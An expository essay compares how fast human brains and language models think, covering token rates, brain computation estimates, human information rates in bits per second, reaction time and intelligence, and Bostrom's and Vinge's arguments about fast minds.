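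Speculative decoding lets a model produce more than one token per pass. A small, quick model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. This works because much of any text is easy to predict. If the large model accepts each token with a probability of 80%, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per pass by Erdil's formula. The output has the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone, so the quality of the text doesn't change.

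### Token rates in 2025 and 2026

Specialised hardware has produced well over 50 tokens per second. The table gives the rate that one user receives. Most of the measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services independently, but the hardware makers chose which results to publicise.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Cerebras | 969 | Cerebras |
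| Llama 4 Maverick (May 2025) | NVIDIA Blackwell | 1,038 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 4 Maverick (May 2025) | Cerebras | 2,522 | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen 3.5 397B (2026) | General-purpose AI chips | 163 | vLLM |
| Kimi K2.6 (May 2026) | Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |

Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate, reported the first result from a customer's workload. Erdil's model gives a maximum of 122 tokens per second for the same Llama model on H100s, even with speculative decoding. Cerebras's later announcement contains both Maverick results. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, ran Qwen at 163 tokens per second when handling one request at a time. *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026) reports that the result for Kimi, a model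 with a trillion parameters, was 6.7 times that of the best service using ordinary AI chips, which means those chips managed about 146 tokens per second.

The highest rate comes from a system designed to avoid the delays in Erdil's model. According to NVIDIA, the system spreads a model over as many as 256 chips and keeps it in fast on-chip memory. The software schedules every transfer between chips in advance, down to the clock tick, so the chips don't have to coordinate transfers as they run. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on a system in NVIDIA's own data centre, or about 0.3 milliseconds per token. But Gemma is a fairly small model, and by Erdil's square-root rule one with 100 times as many parameters would run at about a tenth of that speed.

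Most people use much slower services. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) ranks 87 models by speed, using data from Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, 78 of them produced fewer than 200 tokens per second, and only Mercury 2, a diffusion model, exceeded 1,000. According to NVIDIA, the most popular tools for coding and similar work run at about 60 tokens per second.

At three quarters of a word per token, 60 tokens per second is 45 words per second, and 3,431 tokens per second is nearly 2,600. Erdil estimates that a fast typist writes about one word per second. Language models already write tens to thousands of times faster than people type, although typing is a poor measure of how fast people think.

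### Quality and latency

Erdil argues that a token rate means little without considering quality, since a program that picks tokens at random could produce them much faster still. Developers can speed up a language model by removing layers, but its answers get worse. GPT-3.5 took less time per token than GPT-4, yet Erdil would call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task because it was more likely to make progress.

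Erdil also points out that the usual reasoning implies that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. By his estimate, computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, while a language model running at 50 tokens per second writes only about 20 times faster than a person types. The multiplication ratio is of little use for comparing speeds of thought. He suggests that systems tend to get slower as they become more general.

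Several people who replied to Erdil's post thought that comparing speeds still made sense for tasks both sides can do. A calculator is faster than GPT-4 at multiplication, but their speeds at writing an essay can't be compared because a calculator can't write one. One person suggested focusing on the hardest tasks that both can complete, and estimated that language models are 10 to 100 times faster than people on shared tasks. METR's "several times faster" is lower, perhaps because its tasks include running programs and correcting mistakes as well as writing. Restricting the comparison to shared tasks is sensible, but it gives a different ratio for each kind of task.

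Machines can also match people while being slower. Erdil's example is chess in 1997, when Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at Kasparov's level. Programs on ordinary computers were weaker in normal games, and he argues that they could have matched the best players only with far more time per move. Another commenter doubted that slow play helped the computers, because human experts also played better with extra time and searched moves more selectively. This objection doesn't apply if only the machine gets the extra time.

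Reasoning models make the same trade by writing more before they answer. An answer that needs 5,000 tokens takes 83 seconds at 60 tokens per second but 1.5 seconds at 3,431. A developer could use the extra speed to improve the answer by keeping the 83-second wait and letting the model write about 285,000 tokens.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Because of this trade, Erdil prefers to compare brains and machines by throughput. He puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the same as one H100. Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so the figure is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to do what a brain does.

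Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on that question for the research funder then called Open Philanthropy. The method to which he gives most weight starts from the brain's parts:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them.
2. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.
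3. Reproducing the effect of each arrival might take between 1 and 100 FLOP.
4. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

He thinks this range also covers the computation that determines whether each neuron fires and, though he is less sure of this, learning. Other methods give different ranges.

| Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes and synapses | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
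| Retina, imitated by neural networks | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, compared with an image-recognition program | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit on ordinary computing with 20 watts | About 7 × 10²¹ |

The two retina estimates differ because researchers disagree about what the retina does. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion, which would take a billion calculations per second. But the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to different lighting, and the neural networks that predict its signals use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. These networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires. To estimate the whole brain's computation, researchers multiply either figure by between a thousand and a million, depending on whether they scale up by weight, number of neurons or something else.

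The estimate from communication doesn't require knowing how much arithmetic happens inside a neuron. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* counts each spike that crosses a synapse as a message, and puts the brain at between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ messages per second. Carlsmith's range comes from multiplying this estimate by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in large supercomputers. This works only if brains have a similar ratio, which is uncertain.

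Some researchers believe that estimates based on counting spikes miss much of what neurons do. Tim Dettmers (2015) argued that dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, process information themselves, and that this alone raises the brain's computational complexity by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range allows for some computing in dendrites, and he also mentions a neural-network model of a single neuron that could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. However, noise and redundancy suggest that a computer would not need to imitate every neuron. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures stronger. In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives a probability of less than 10% that more than 10²¹ is needed.

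These figures estimate how much computing would be enough to match what the brain can do, not how much computing the brain "really" does. Carlsmith compares the second question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Someone can work out how many bricks would be enough to bridge the same river, but no number of bricks is equivalent to the steel. His estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory, can move data quickly and has the right software, which may be very hard to create.

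Erdil takes his own estimate too far. A pass through a leading model in 2024 took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP, so he says the brain has enough capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. This assumes that the brain can do any 10¹⁵ operations per second in any order. If the brain manages only about a hundred serial steps per second, as Bostrom says, 200 matrix multiplications in series would take it around two seconds for each token. Like clock rate, throughput alone cannot show which system is faster.

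### Twenty watts and 700 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 draws 700, or 35 times as much. If both perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does 35 times as much computing per unit of energy. But Carlsmith's range for the brain is wide. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain would be about a third as efficient as the chip, and at 10¹⁷ it would be 3,500 times as efficient.

A large model runs on several chips and serves many people at once, so a single chip is also the wrong unit for many purposes. In one of Erdil's most economical arrangements, seven H100s run Llama 3 70B for 136 requests at once, each at 107 tokens per second. If every chip draws its full 700 watts, that is 36 watts per request, not counting cooling and other equipment. For GPT-4, he assumes 100 chips and 213 requests, which comes to 329 watts per request. The brain uses less power than either, and it does much more than write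 text.

Some defenders of the argument from switching rates think energy use supports their side. In the replies to Erdil's post, one of them compared power density, the power used per unit of volume. A processor that gives off 100 watts per square centimetre and is a millimetre thick uses about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre. The brain uses about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, or 100,000 times less. Up to a point, engineers can run a circuit faster by supplying more power, so if they could build one that does what the brain does, they could run it much faster than biology allows.

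This is a reasonable argument about what is possible, but it adds less than it appears to. Chips are hot largely because their transistors switch so often, so high power density is partly another measure of fast switching. Designers can also use the extra power to do more work in parallel, which would not speed up any single train of thought.

### What hardware could allow

Yudkowsky and Soares would accept much of what Erdil says about present-day models, because their claim concerns what physics permits. Their figure of 1,000 operations counts only the steps in simulating a neuron that have to happen one after another, known as serial depth. If imitating a spike took a million operations but only a thousand had to run in sequence, a large enough machine could finish as quickly as if there were only a thousand in total. Critics who say that a neuron does far more computing than a thousand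 operations therefore refute the claim only if the extra work is serial.

Matrix multiplication shows how large the difference can be. To multiply a list of 10,000 numbers by a 10,000-by-10,000 grid, a computer must calculate 100 million products and then add them up in 10,000 groups. With enough circuits, it could calculate all the products at once and then, adding in pairs, sum every group in 14 rounds. That makes 15 serial steps, so a language model that does 200 such multiplications in sequence for each token would need 3,000 steps per token. If each step took 10 nanoseconds, a token would take 0.03 milliseconds, and the machine could produce about 33,000 tokens per second. No existing chip has nearly enough circuits, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to move data between them. Still, the serial depth of a language model allows speeds far above those of present hardware.

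In reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips suggested giving every connection in a network its own multiplier. He calculated that a model with 175 billion parameters would then need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 and could run about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil answered that even light would be too slow for this. A chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal could cross it only about 300,000 times per second, which is only 300 times the engineer's figure of 1,000 steps per second for the brain. The engineer proposed many smaller chips with optical links, but Erdil thought this would delay each token in much the same way. The engineer accepted that such a machine would be very expensive and expected slower systems that share hardware to be far better value.

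A faster machine could be smaller if the model it runs were smaller. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (Gwern, 2025) suggests that a programming task that takes a model 1.5 seconds at 1,500 tokens per second could eventually take about 10 milliseconds. The speedup would come from methods such as wiring a model's parameters permanently into a chip, letting each token stand for more text, and training smaller models to imitate larger ones. Gwern presents this as a guess. Some of the methods might reduce quality, and their gains may not multiply when combined.

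The claim that machines think ten million times faster than people has no support, because it compares two switching rates, neither of which is a rate of thinking. Current models do perform serial steps and write text much faster than people. Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000 remains possible for future hardware, but it depends on the serial depth of the computation behind human thought and on whether anyone can write software that performs it, and nobody knows either. They say there is no consensus on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron deciding whether to fire, though a serial depth of well over 1,000 would surprise them. A depth of 100,000 would reduce their factor to 100.

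## How fast people think, and whether faster people are more intelligent

Researchers measure thinking speed from what people do, because a neuron's firing rate does not show how fast a person thinks. The simplest measure is reaction time, the delay between a signal and the person's response. Another is the information rate, in bits per second, which also accounts for how many responses the person had to choose from. Answering a yes-or-no question takes one bit if both answers are equally likely, and choosing one of eight equally likely options takes three.

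In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had participants watch up to ten lamps and press the matching key when one lit up. Their reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later, measured the choices in bits, and found that people gained information at a steady rate of about 5 bits per second. At that rate each extra bit takes a fifth of a second, so doubling the lamps from two to four adds as much time as doubling them from four to eight. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects this result and many others, and concludes that people operate at about 10 bits per second in almost everything they do.

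### The typist's 10 bits per second

Their main example is a skilled typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words per minute:

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English contains only about one bit per character. The figure is so low because English is very predictable. Most readers who see "the next let" can guess the following letters, so those letters carry little information. If a typist instead chose among 32 equally likely keys, every keystroke would take 5 bits, and ten keystrokes per second would total 50 bits per second. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

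The general formula subtracts noise from the total variety of a person's actions:

$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C), \qquad H(A) = -\sum_i p(a_i)\log_2 p(a_i)$$

- $A$ is the range of actions the person might take in the next second, and $p(a_i)$ is the probability of each one.
- $H(A)$ is the entropy, the uncertainty in bits of someone trying to predict the action.
- $C$ is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far.
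- $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the context, which counts as noise.
- $I$ is the information rate in bits per second.

Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A typist who makes no mistakes has zero noise, because anyone with the manuscript could predict every keystroke.

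The calculation works only for a specific task, because the task determines which differences between actions matter. In typing, pressing another key changes the text, but taking 92 milliseconds over a keystroke instead of 91 does not. Without a task, theEntropy depends on how precisely movements are recorded. Recording them to the nearest micron gives far more possible actions, and so a higher entropy, than recording them to the nearest centimetre. Zheng and Meister give these rates for other activities.

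| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
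| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one of them takes about 65 bits. A record-holder looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, which gives 11.8 bits per second. A deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the champion memorised one in 12.74 seconds.

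Some of the spread in the table comes from different ways of counting. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives 39 bits per second for speech measured by sounds, but estimates about 13 when it is measured by words. Zheng and Meister accept that the higher figure includes redundancy, the predictable part of the signal, which they removed from their figure for the typist. They consider many of their numbers reliable only to within a factor of two.

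### A billion bits per second from the senses

The senses take in far more than this. A cone, one of the light-sensitive cells in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has about 6 million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister divide the round figure of 1 billion by 10 to get a ratio of 100 million, which they suggest may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

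The ratio depends on where the data rate is measured. The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres. If each fibre fires 50 times per second and each spike carries 2 bits, the nerve transmits 100 million bits per second, less than a tenth of what the cones can transmit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million bits per second, based on recordings from guinea pigs. That estimate reduces the ratio to a million.

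The ratio also compares two different quantities. The billion bits include everything the cones can transmit, such as the grain of the typist's desk, while the 10 bits include only what affects the typing. Much of the gap therefore comes from these definitions. But Zheng and Meister's puzzle does not depend entirely on the ratio, because a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person.

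They think much of the explanation is that the eye and the first visual areas of the brain process all parts of an image in parallel, whereas people think about one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, people have to delay the second. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, and that why they can't is "a deep mystery".

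One suggestion is that nervous systems first evolved to steer animals towards food and away from predators. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it would not have needed several plans at once. This may explain how the limit arose, but not what maintains it in a brain with so many neurons. Zheng and Meister also speculate that the brain needs its billions of neurons to keep switching between small tasks, as a driver does when glancing from the road to the mirror to the speedometer.

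### Movements that people do not think about

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the 10 bits leave out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times (2024). He still found the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight".

Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that posture carries about 465 bits per second. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each one 10 equally likely positions, which take 3.3 bits, and records them 10 times per second. But the estimate treats every position as equally likely at every moment, a mistake that Zheng and Meister avoided with the keyboard. Someone standing still will be in nearly the same posture a tenth of a second later, so the true rate could be much lower, although recording the angles more finely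 would raise the estimate.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly in perception. In one experiment they consider, kittens were raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this restriction perfectly would take only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example shows that a lasting change in the brain may involve very little information, but it does not answer an objection about walking.

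*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions by interpreting the 10 bits per second as the rate at which people make high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn a few times per second. Each turn also requires a grip, coordinated muscles and constant small corrections, but these carry out a choice already counted in the 10 bits. On this reading, Sauerbrei is right about the body, and Zheng and Meister are right about deliberate choices. Their subtitle, about why we "live" at 10 bits per second, implies a broader claim.

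Jiang's distinction is harder to apply when the movement is the task. A tightrope walker's balance corrections decide whether the walker falls, so by Zheng and Meister's rule they should count. The fastest arm movements in the table reached only 12 bits per second, but those participants moved between a few targets and did not have to control the whole body. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for a whole animal either. Zheng and Meister surveyed researchers who study fly vision and found no attempt to do so. They calculated 0.62 bits per second from published data on how a tethered fly turns when its surroundings rotate, but this covers only one dimension of flight.

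Another objection is that people think faster than their fingers or mouths can move. Elon Musk has given this as a reason for Neuralink, his brain implant company. Zheng and Meister answer that blindfolded cube solvers spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it. If slow hands were the bottleneck, looking should take much less time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. An existing implant that decodes imagined handwriting produces 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, which is slower than typing. Such results can't settle the question, because the speed may reflect the limits of the device. Jiang accepts that a faster inner stream of plans could exist.

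### Why 10 bits cannot be divided into a computer's bit rate

The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with Meister and Zheng, contrasts the brain's 10 bits per second with 50,000 for an old dial-up connection and 100 million for modern Wi-Fi. The ten-million-fold difference between Wi-Fi and thought means very little, because engineers count every bit a connection can carry, whether or not it is predictable or important.

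The bit rate measured for a typist depends on how the typing is recorded. A computer commonly stores each character of English as 8 bits, so it would record ten keystrokes per second as 80 bits per second. A video of the typist's hands might take up millions of bits per second, even though the typing speed is the same.

A fair comparison must give both sides the same task and count in the same way. A language model that writes 60 tokens, or about 45 words, per second produces 225 bits per second if each word counts as 5 bits, as it does for the typist. That is about 22 times the typist's rate. The ratio is the same in words, since the typist writes 2 words per second, so converting to bits adds nothing and the ratio still compares writing speeds rather than speeds of thought.

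The information rate also leaves out most of the work behind a difficult decision. A chess player who spends a minute choosing among 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, or about 0.08 bits per second, however good the move is. A judge who answers yes or no after considering a case for a month produces one bit. Both would have a higher rate if they decided faster. The measure therefore suits fast tasks with definite right answers, such as copying and sorting, much better than it suits the tasks for which people most admire intelligence.

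Zheng and Meister go beyond their evidence in their claims about machines. They expect machines to excel at every task people now perform, simply because computing power doubles every two years, and they imagine roads built for machines that think at thousands of bits per second. But computing power grows mostly in throughput, not serial speed, and even a machine with a very high information rate would have to choose the right actions. Their StarCraft example does show that a fair test must limit speed, since programs may compete against people in tournaments only if they act no faster than a human can, so that they cannot win just by issuing more commands.

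### Reaction times and test scores

The belief that quick people are clever is better supported than the ratios comparing brains with Wi-Fi. Sheppard and Vernon's 2008 review of 172 studies, with 53,542 participants, found that people with higher intelligence scores tend to have shorter reaction times. Some psychologists infer that faster brains make people more intelligent. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (2023), Schirner, Deco and Ritter tested whether more intelligent people are also faster at hard problems.

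The researchers used data from 1,176 participants in the Human Connectome Project, which scanned the brains of healthy adults aged 22 to 35 and gave them a range of tests. Two of the tests measured speed on simple tasks: sorting cards under changing rules and comparing patterns. A third, with no time limit, had 24 increasingly hard puzzles in which people worked out the rule behind a pattern. The researchers also calculated each person's *g*, the general factor behind scores on different mental tests. The table shows how these measures correlated.

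| Measure | Correlation with *g* | Correlation with number of puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at sorting cards | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Speed at comparing patterns | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Median time per correct puzzle answer | 0.50 | 0.72 |

In the first two rows, people with higher scores were faster at simple tasks, as in the older research. Schirner and colleagues call the correlations in the 2008 review strong, but those in their own sample are modest. Squaring the correlations shows that *g* shares about 18% of its variation with card sorting and 6% with comparing patterns. The two speed tests correlate at only 0.42, so "mental speed" is not a single quantity even among people.

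The last row shows the opposite pattern, with higher scorers taking longer on the puzzles they got right. This could be just because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so better solvers reach harder puzzles, which take everyone longer. Schirner and colleagues checked this by comparing times on each puzzle separately, and found that people with higher scores were faster on the first eight puzzles but slower on the other sixteen.

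Guessing might account for part of the reversal. The researchers compared only the times of correct answers, and a weak solver who gets a very hard puzzle right may have guessed. Guessing is likely to be quicker than working out the rule, so lucky guesses could make weak solvers look faster at solving the hardest puzzles than they really are. Even so, the results clearly conflict with the idea that intelligent people do every kind of thinking faster.

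### A model of slow and careful decisions

Schirner and colleagues built computer models of the brains of 650 participants to explain the pattern. Each model has 379 regions, whose connection strengths are based on scans of the person's nerve fibres. Each region has one group of neurons that excites others and one that inhibits them. The researchers adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between each pair of regions until the model's functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in different regions rises and falls together, matched that in the person's brain scans. The average correlation between model and person exceeded 0.97.

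They then connected each model to a small circuit that chooses between two options, A and B. The circuit has a group of neurons for each option in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and another in the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Evidence for A excites the A groups and inhibits the B groups. The circuit chooses the option whose prefrontal group first reaches 40 spikes per second. The evidence favours A only slightly, so random fluctuations sometimes cause the circuit to choose B.

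When the input from the rest of the brain was weak and the signals to the two parietal groups were more synchronised, the circuit collected evidence for longer and made fewer mistakes. With stronger, less synchronised input, it decided sooner and made more mistakes. Weak input also made the contents of working memory harder to overwrite. That would help someone who has to remember the first step of a puzzle while working on the next, but hinder someone whose task changes rapidly.

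The models of people who had solved more puzzles were slower and more accurate, as were the people themselves. For one pair of brain regions, the average puzzle scores of groups of participants correlated at 0.69 with the models' decision time and at 0.77 with their accuracy. The correlations would be much weaker for individuals, because averaging over a group removes most of the differences between its members. The result also depended on where the researchers attached the circuit. Of the 90 pairs of regions they tried, 57 showed a significant link between puzzle scores and decision time, but only 19 showed a link between puzzle scores and accuracy that was significant.

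Evidence from the scans alone is weaker. A person's average functional connectivity had a correlation of only 0.13 with the time taken over puzzles, and no significant correlation with *g*. People with higher connectivity were slower on easy and hard puzzles alike, whereas people with higher intelligence were slower only on the hard ones. Connectivity alone can't explain why the relationship between intelligence and speed reverses as puzzles get harder. Schirner and colleagues suggest that what matters is the ability to switch between fast and slow processing according to the problem, but the decision circuit only makes a single choice between two options and does not solve the puzzles.

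The simulation shows that a brain could gain accuracy by deciding more slowly, and it provides a specific mechanism that other researchers can test. It does not show that this mechanism causes differences in intelligence, and Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may be one of infinitely many that would fit the data.

### Whether extra speed raises intelligence

Quick reactions and high test scores could be correlated without either causing the other. Reaction times lengthen with age, and this slowing correlates strongly with decline in other mental abilities. According to research that Schirner and colleagues cite, reaction times also predict death better than high blood pressure or obesity does, and account for two thirds of the link between intelligence and death. A long reaction time may therefore be partly a sign of poor health that also lowers test scores.

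Experiments can separate these possibilities by changing people's speed. Schirner and colleagues mention an important counterargument to the faster-brain theory: people can train their processing speed, but the improvement does not transfer to tests they have not practised. In *Faster, but Not Smarter*, Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues raised mental speed with nicotine, but intelligence test scores did not improve. Such findings are evidence against the idea that a little more speed directly raises scores. They are weaker evidence about the effect of having a faster brain from birth, because a drug acts only briefly and a child with a faster brain might learn more over the years.

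None of these results transfers directly to machines. People with quick reactions may also differ from others in health, age, attention and the wiring of their brains, and any of these could affect their test scores. A program can run on a faster chip without changing in any other way, and if it has no time limit, it will give the same answers, right or wrong, sooner. Differences in speed between people are also tiny compared with the factor of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible for future hardware, and a correlation within a narrow range cannot show what happens so far outside it.

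The finding that high scorers answer more slowly doesn't transfer directly to machines either. Reasoning models also tend to do better on hard problems when they write out more steps, but a machine could take those extra steps and still finish before a person. Schirner and colleagues compared people who spent different amounts of time on a problem. They could not compare the same person thinking at two speeds, the comparison that matters for a machine on faster hardware.

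## What a mind gains from running faster

Nobody has run the same human mind at two speeds, so claims about what a machine would gain from faster hardware come from thought experiments, arithmetic, and tests on programs given more or less computing power.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many areas. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, so it can solve problems that people can't in practice.

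His simplest example of speed is a whole brain emulation, a program that imitates a brain in detail, running on fast hardware. The blogger Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage. At 10,000 times the speed of a brain, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 years is about 8.8 million hours, and a millionth of that is 8.8 hours. (Bostrom is less careful about a friend's falling teacup, which he says the 10,000-fold mind could watch for several hours. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like 75 minutes.)

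The outside world would seem very slow to a mind running a million times faster than a person. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, which would feel like 18 hours to that mind. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds that need to talk often to move into the same building.

To illustrate collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares adding people with adding speed. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching for it would find it only a little sooner than one.

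In the discussion below the post, one reader doubted that MegaEarth would make discoveries in proportion to its size. He had calculated from four lists of important advances that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, since researchers can't keep up with everything their colleagues publish. Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist who works on graphene, a material made of a single layer of carbon atoms, said that his first experiment in the field was simple, the second much harder, and the third harder still.

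The reader had not published his figures, so they are weak evidence. If communication between scientists is the limit, one very fast mind would avoid it, but if easy discoveries run out, its millennium of work would produce less and less.

### A dog's mind at high speed

The best-known argument against relying on speed comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, about twenty years before Bostrom's book. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would need more than speed, though he found it hard to say exactly what.

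In *Re: Genius dogs*, a message to an online mailing list, Sandberg (1997) replied to Bostrom, who had asked whether a human or a dog brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. Sandberg made a similar distinction between qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, and quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He argued that speed increases only quantitative intelligence, so an uploaded dog would still be a dog after living for millennia.

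These are intuitions about an experiment that nobody can perform, but some programs do behave like the dog. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network to play chess. If the network picks each move in a single pass, it has an Elo rating of about 1,658 on Braun's scale. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points.) On a chip a million times faster, the network would pick the same moves and have the same rating. But when it guides a search through possible moves and replies, it reaches 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Extra speed can improve a player's moves only if the player has a way to use the extra steps.

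People can use extra steps to write down a result, find a mistake in it the next day and invent a better method, such as long division. So the dog argument does not show that a person would gain as little from speed as a dog would. But the progress of the last thousand years came from many people, who argued with each other, ran experiments and trained their successors. A single mind might spend a thousand years repeating the same ideas. Vinge guessed that a human mind running a million times faster would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", though it would experience about 38,000 years in two of those weeks.

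### Doing any computation by hand

One might object to the dog argument that all differences in quality are really differences in speed. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and most computer scientists accept that it can carry out any computation. A patient person with enough paper can follow the same rules. If a superintelligence is a program, that person could work through it by hand and reach the same answers, only more slowly.

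Doing a large language model's arithmetic by hand would be impractical even for a person who thought a million times faster. Llama 3 70B needs about 140 billion arithmetic steps for each token. At ten seconds per step, a person would need about 44,000 years per token. With a million-fold speed-up, one token would take 16 days and a 100-token answer more than four years. An H100 chip would finish the same answer in a few seconds. The person would also need a copy of the model's 70 billion parameters, which would fill a stack of paper seven kilometres high at 1,000 numbers to a sheet.

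Even with unlimited time and paper, the person would be following a method that somebody else had found. If the model answered a question about kidney disease correctly, so would the person, without needing to know what a kidney is. In his message to the mailing list, Bostrom imagined a dog house that works as a Turing machine and simulates the brain of a human genius. Sandberg replied that the dogs are no more intelligent than the neurons in a brain, because the intelligence belongs to the system as a whole. If following the steps of a computation were enough to make a person superintelligent, it would make the dogs superintelligent too.

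If time and memory are infinite, quality does reduce to speed, because a person who hasn't been given the method could write out every possible program in order of length and test each one. But each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs, so a million-fold speed-up would let the person try programs only 20 bits longer than before, about two and a half characters of ordinary computer text. The person would also need some way to recognise the right program.

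### What a million-fold speed-up buys

The gain from a faster mind depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. The table assumes that a computer runs a million times faster for the same amount of time as before.

| Task | How work grows with size *n* | Gain from a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading *n* pages | *n* | 1,000,000 times as many pages |
| Comparing every pair among *n* records | *n*² | 1,000 times as many records |
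| Trying every setting of *n* on-off switches | 2ⁿ | 20 more switches |
| Looking *n* half-moves ahead in chess | 35ⁿ | 3.9 more half-moves |
| The same chess search with ideal pruning | (√35)ⁿ | 7.8 more half-moves |

A half-move is a move by one player, and the fourth row assumes 35 legal moves in each position. The gain is the base-35 logarithm of a million, which is 3.9 half-moves. Pruning means skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. At best, it reduces the number of positions to about its square root, which doubles the depth the search can reach.

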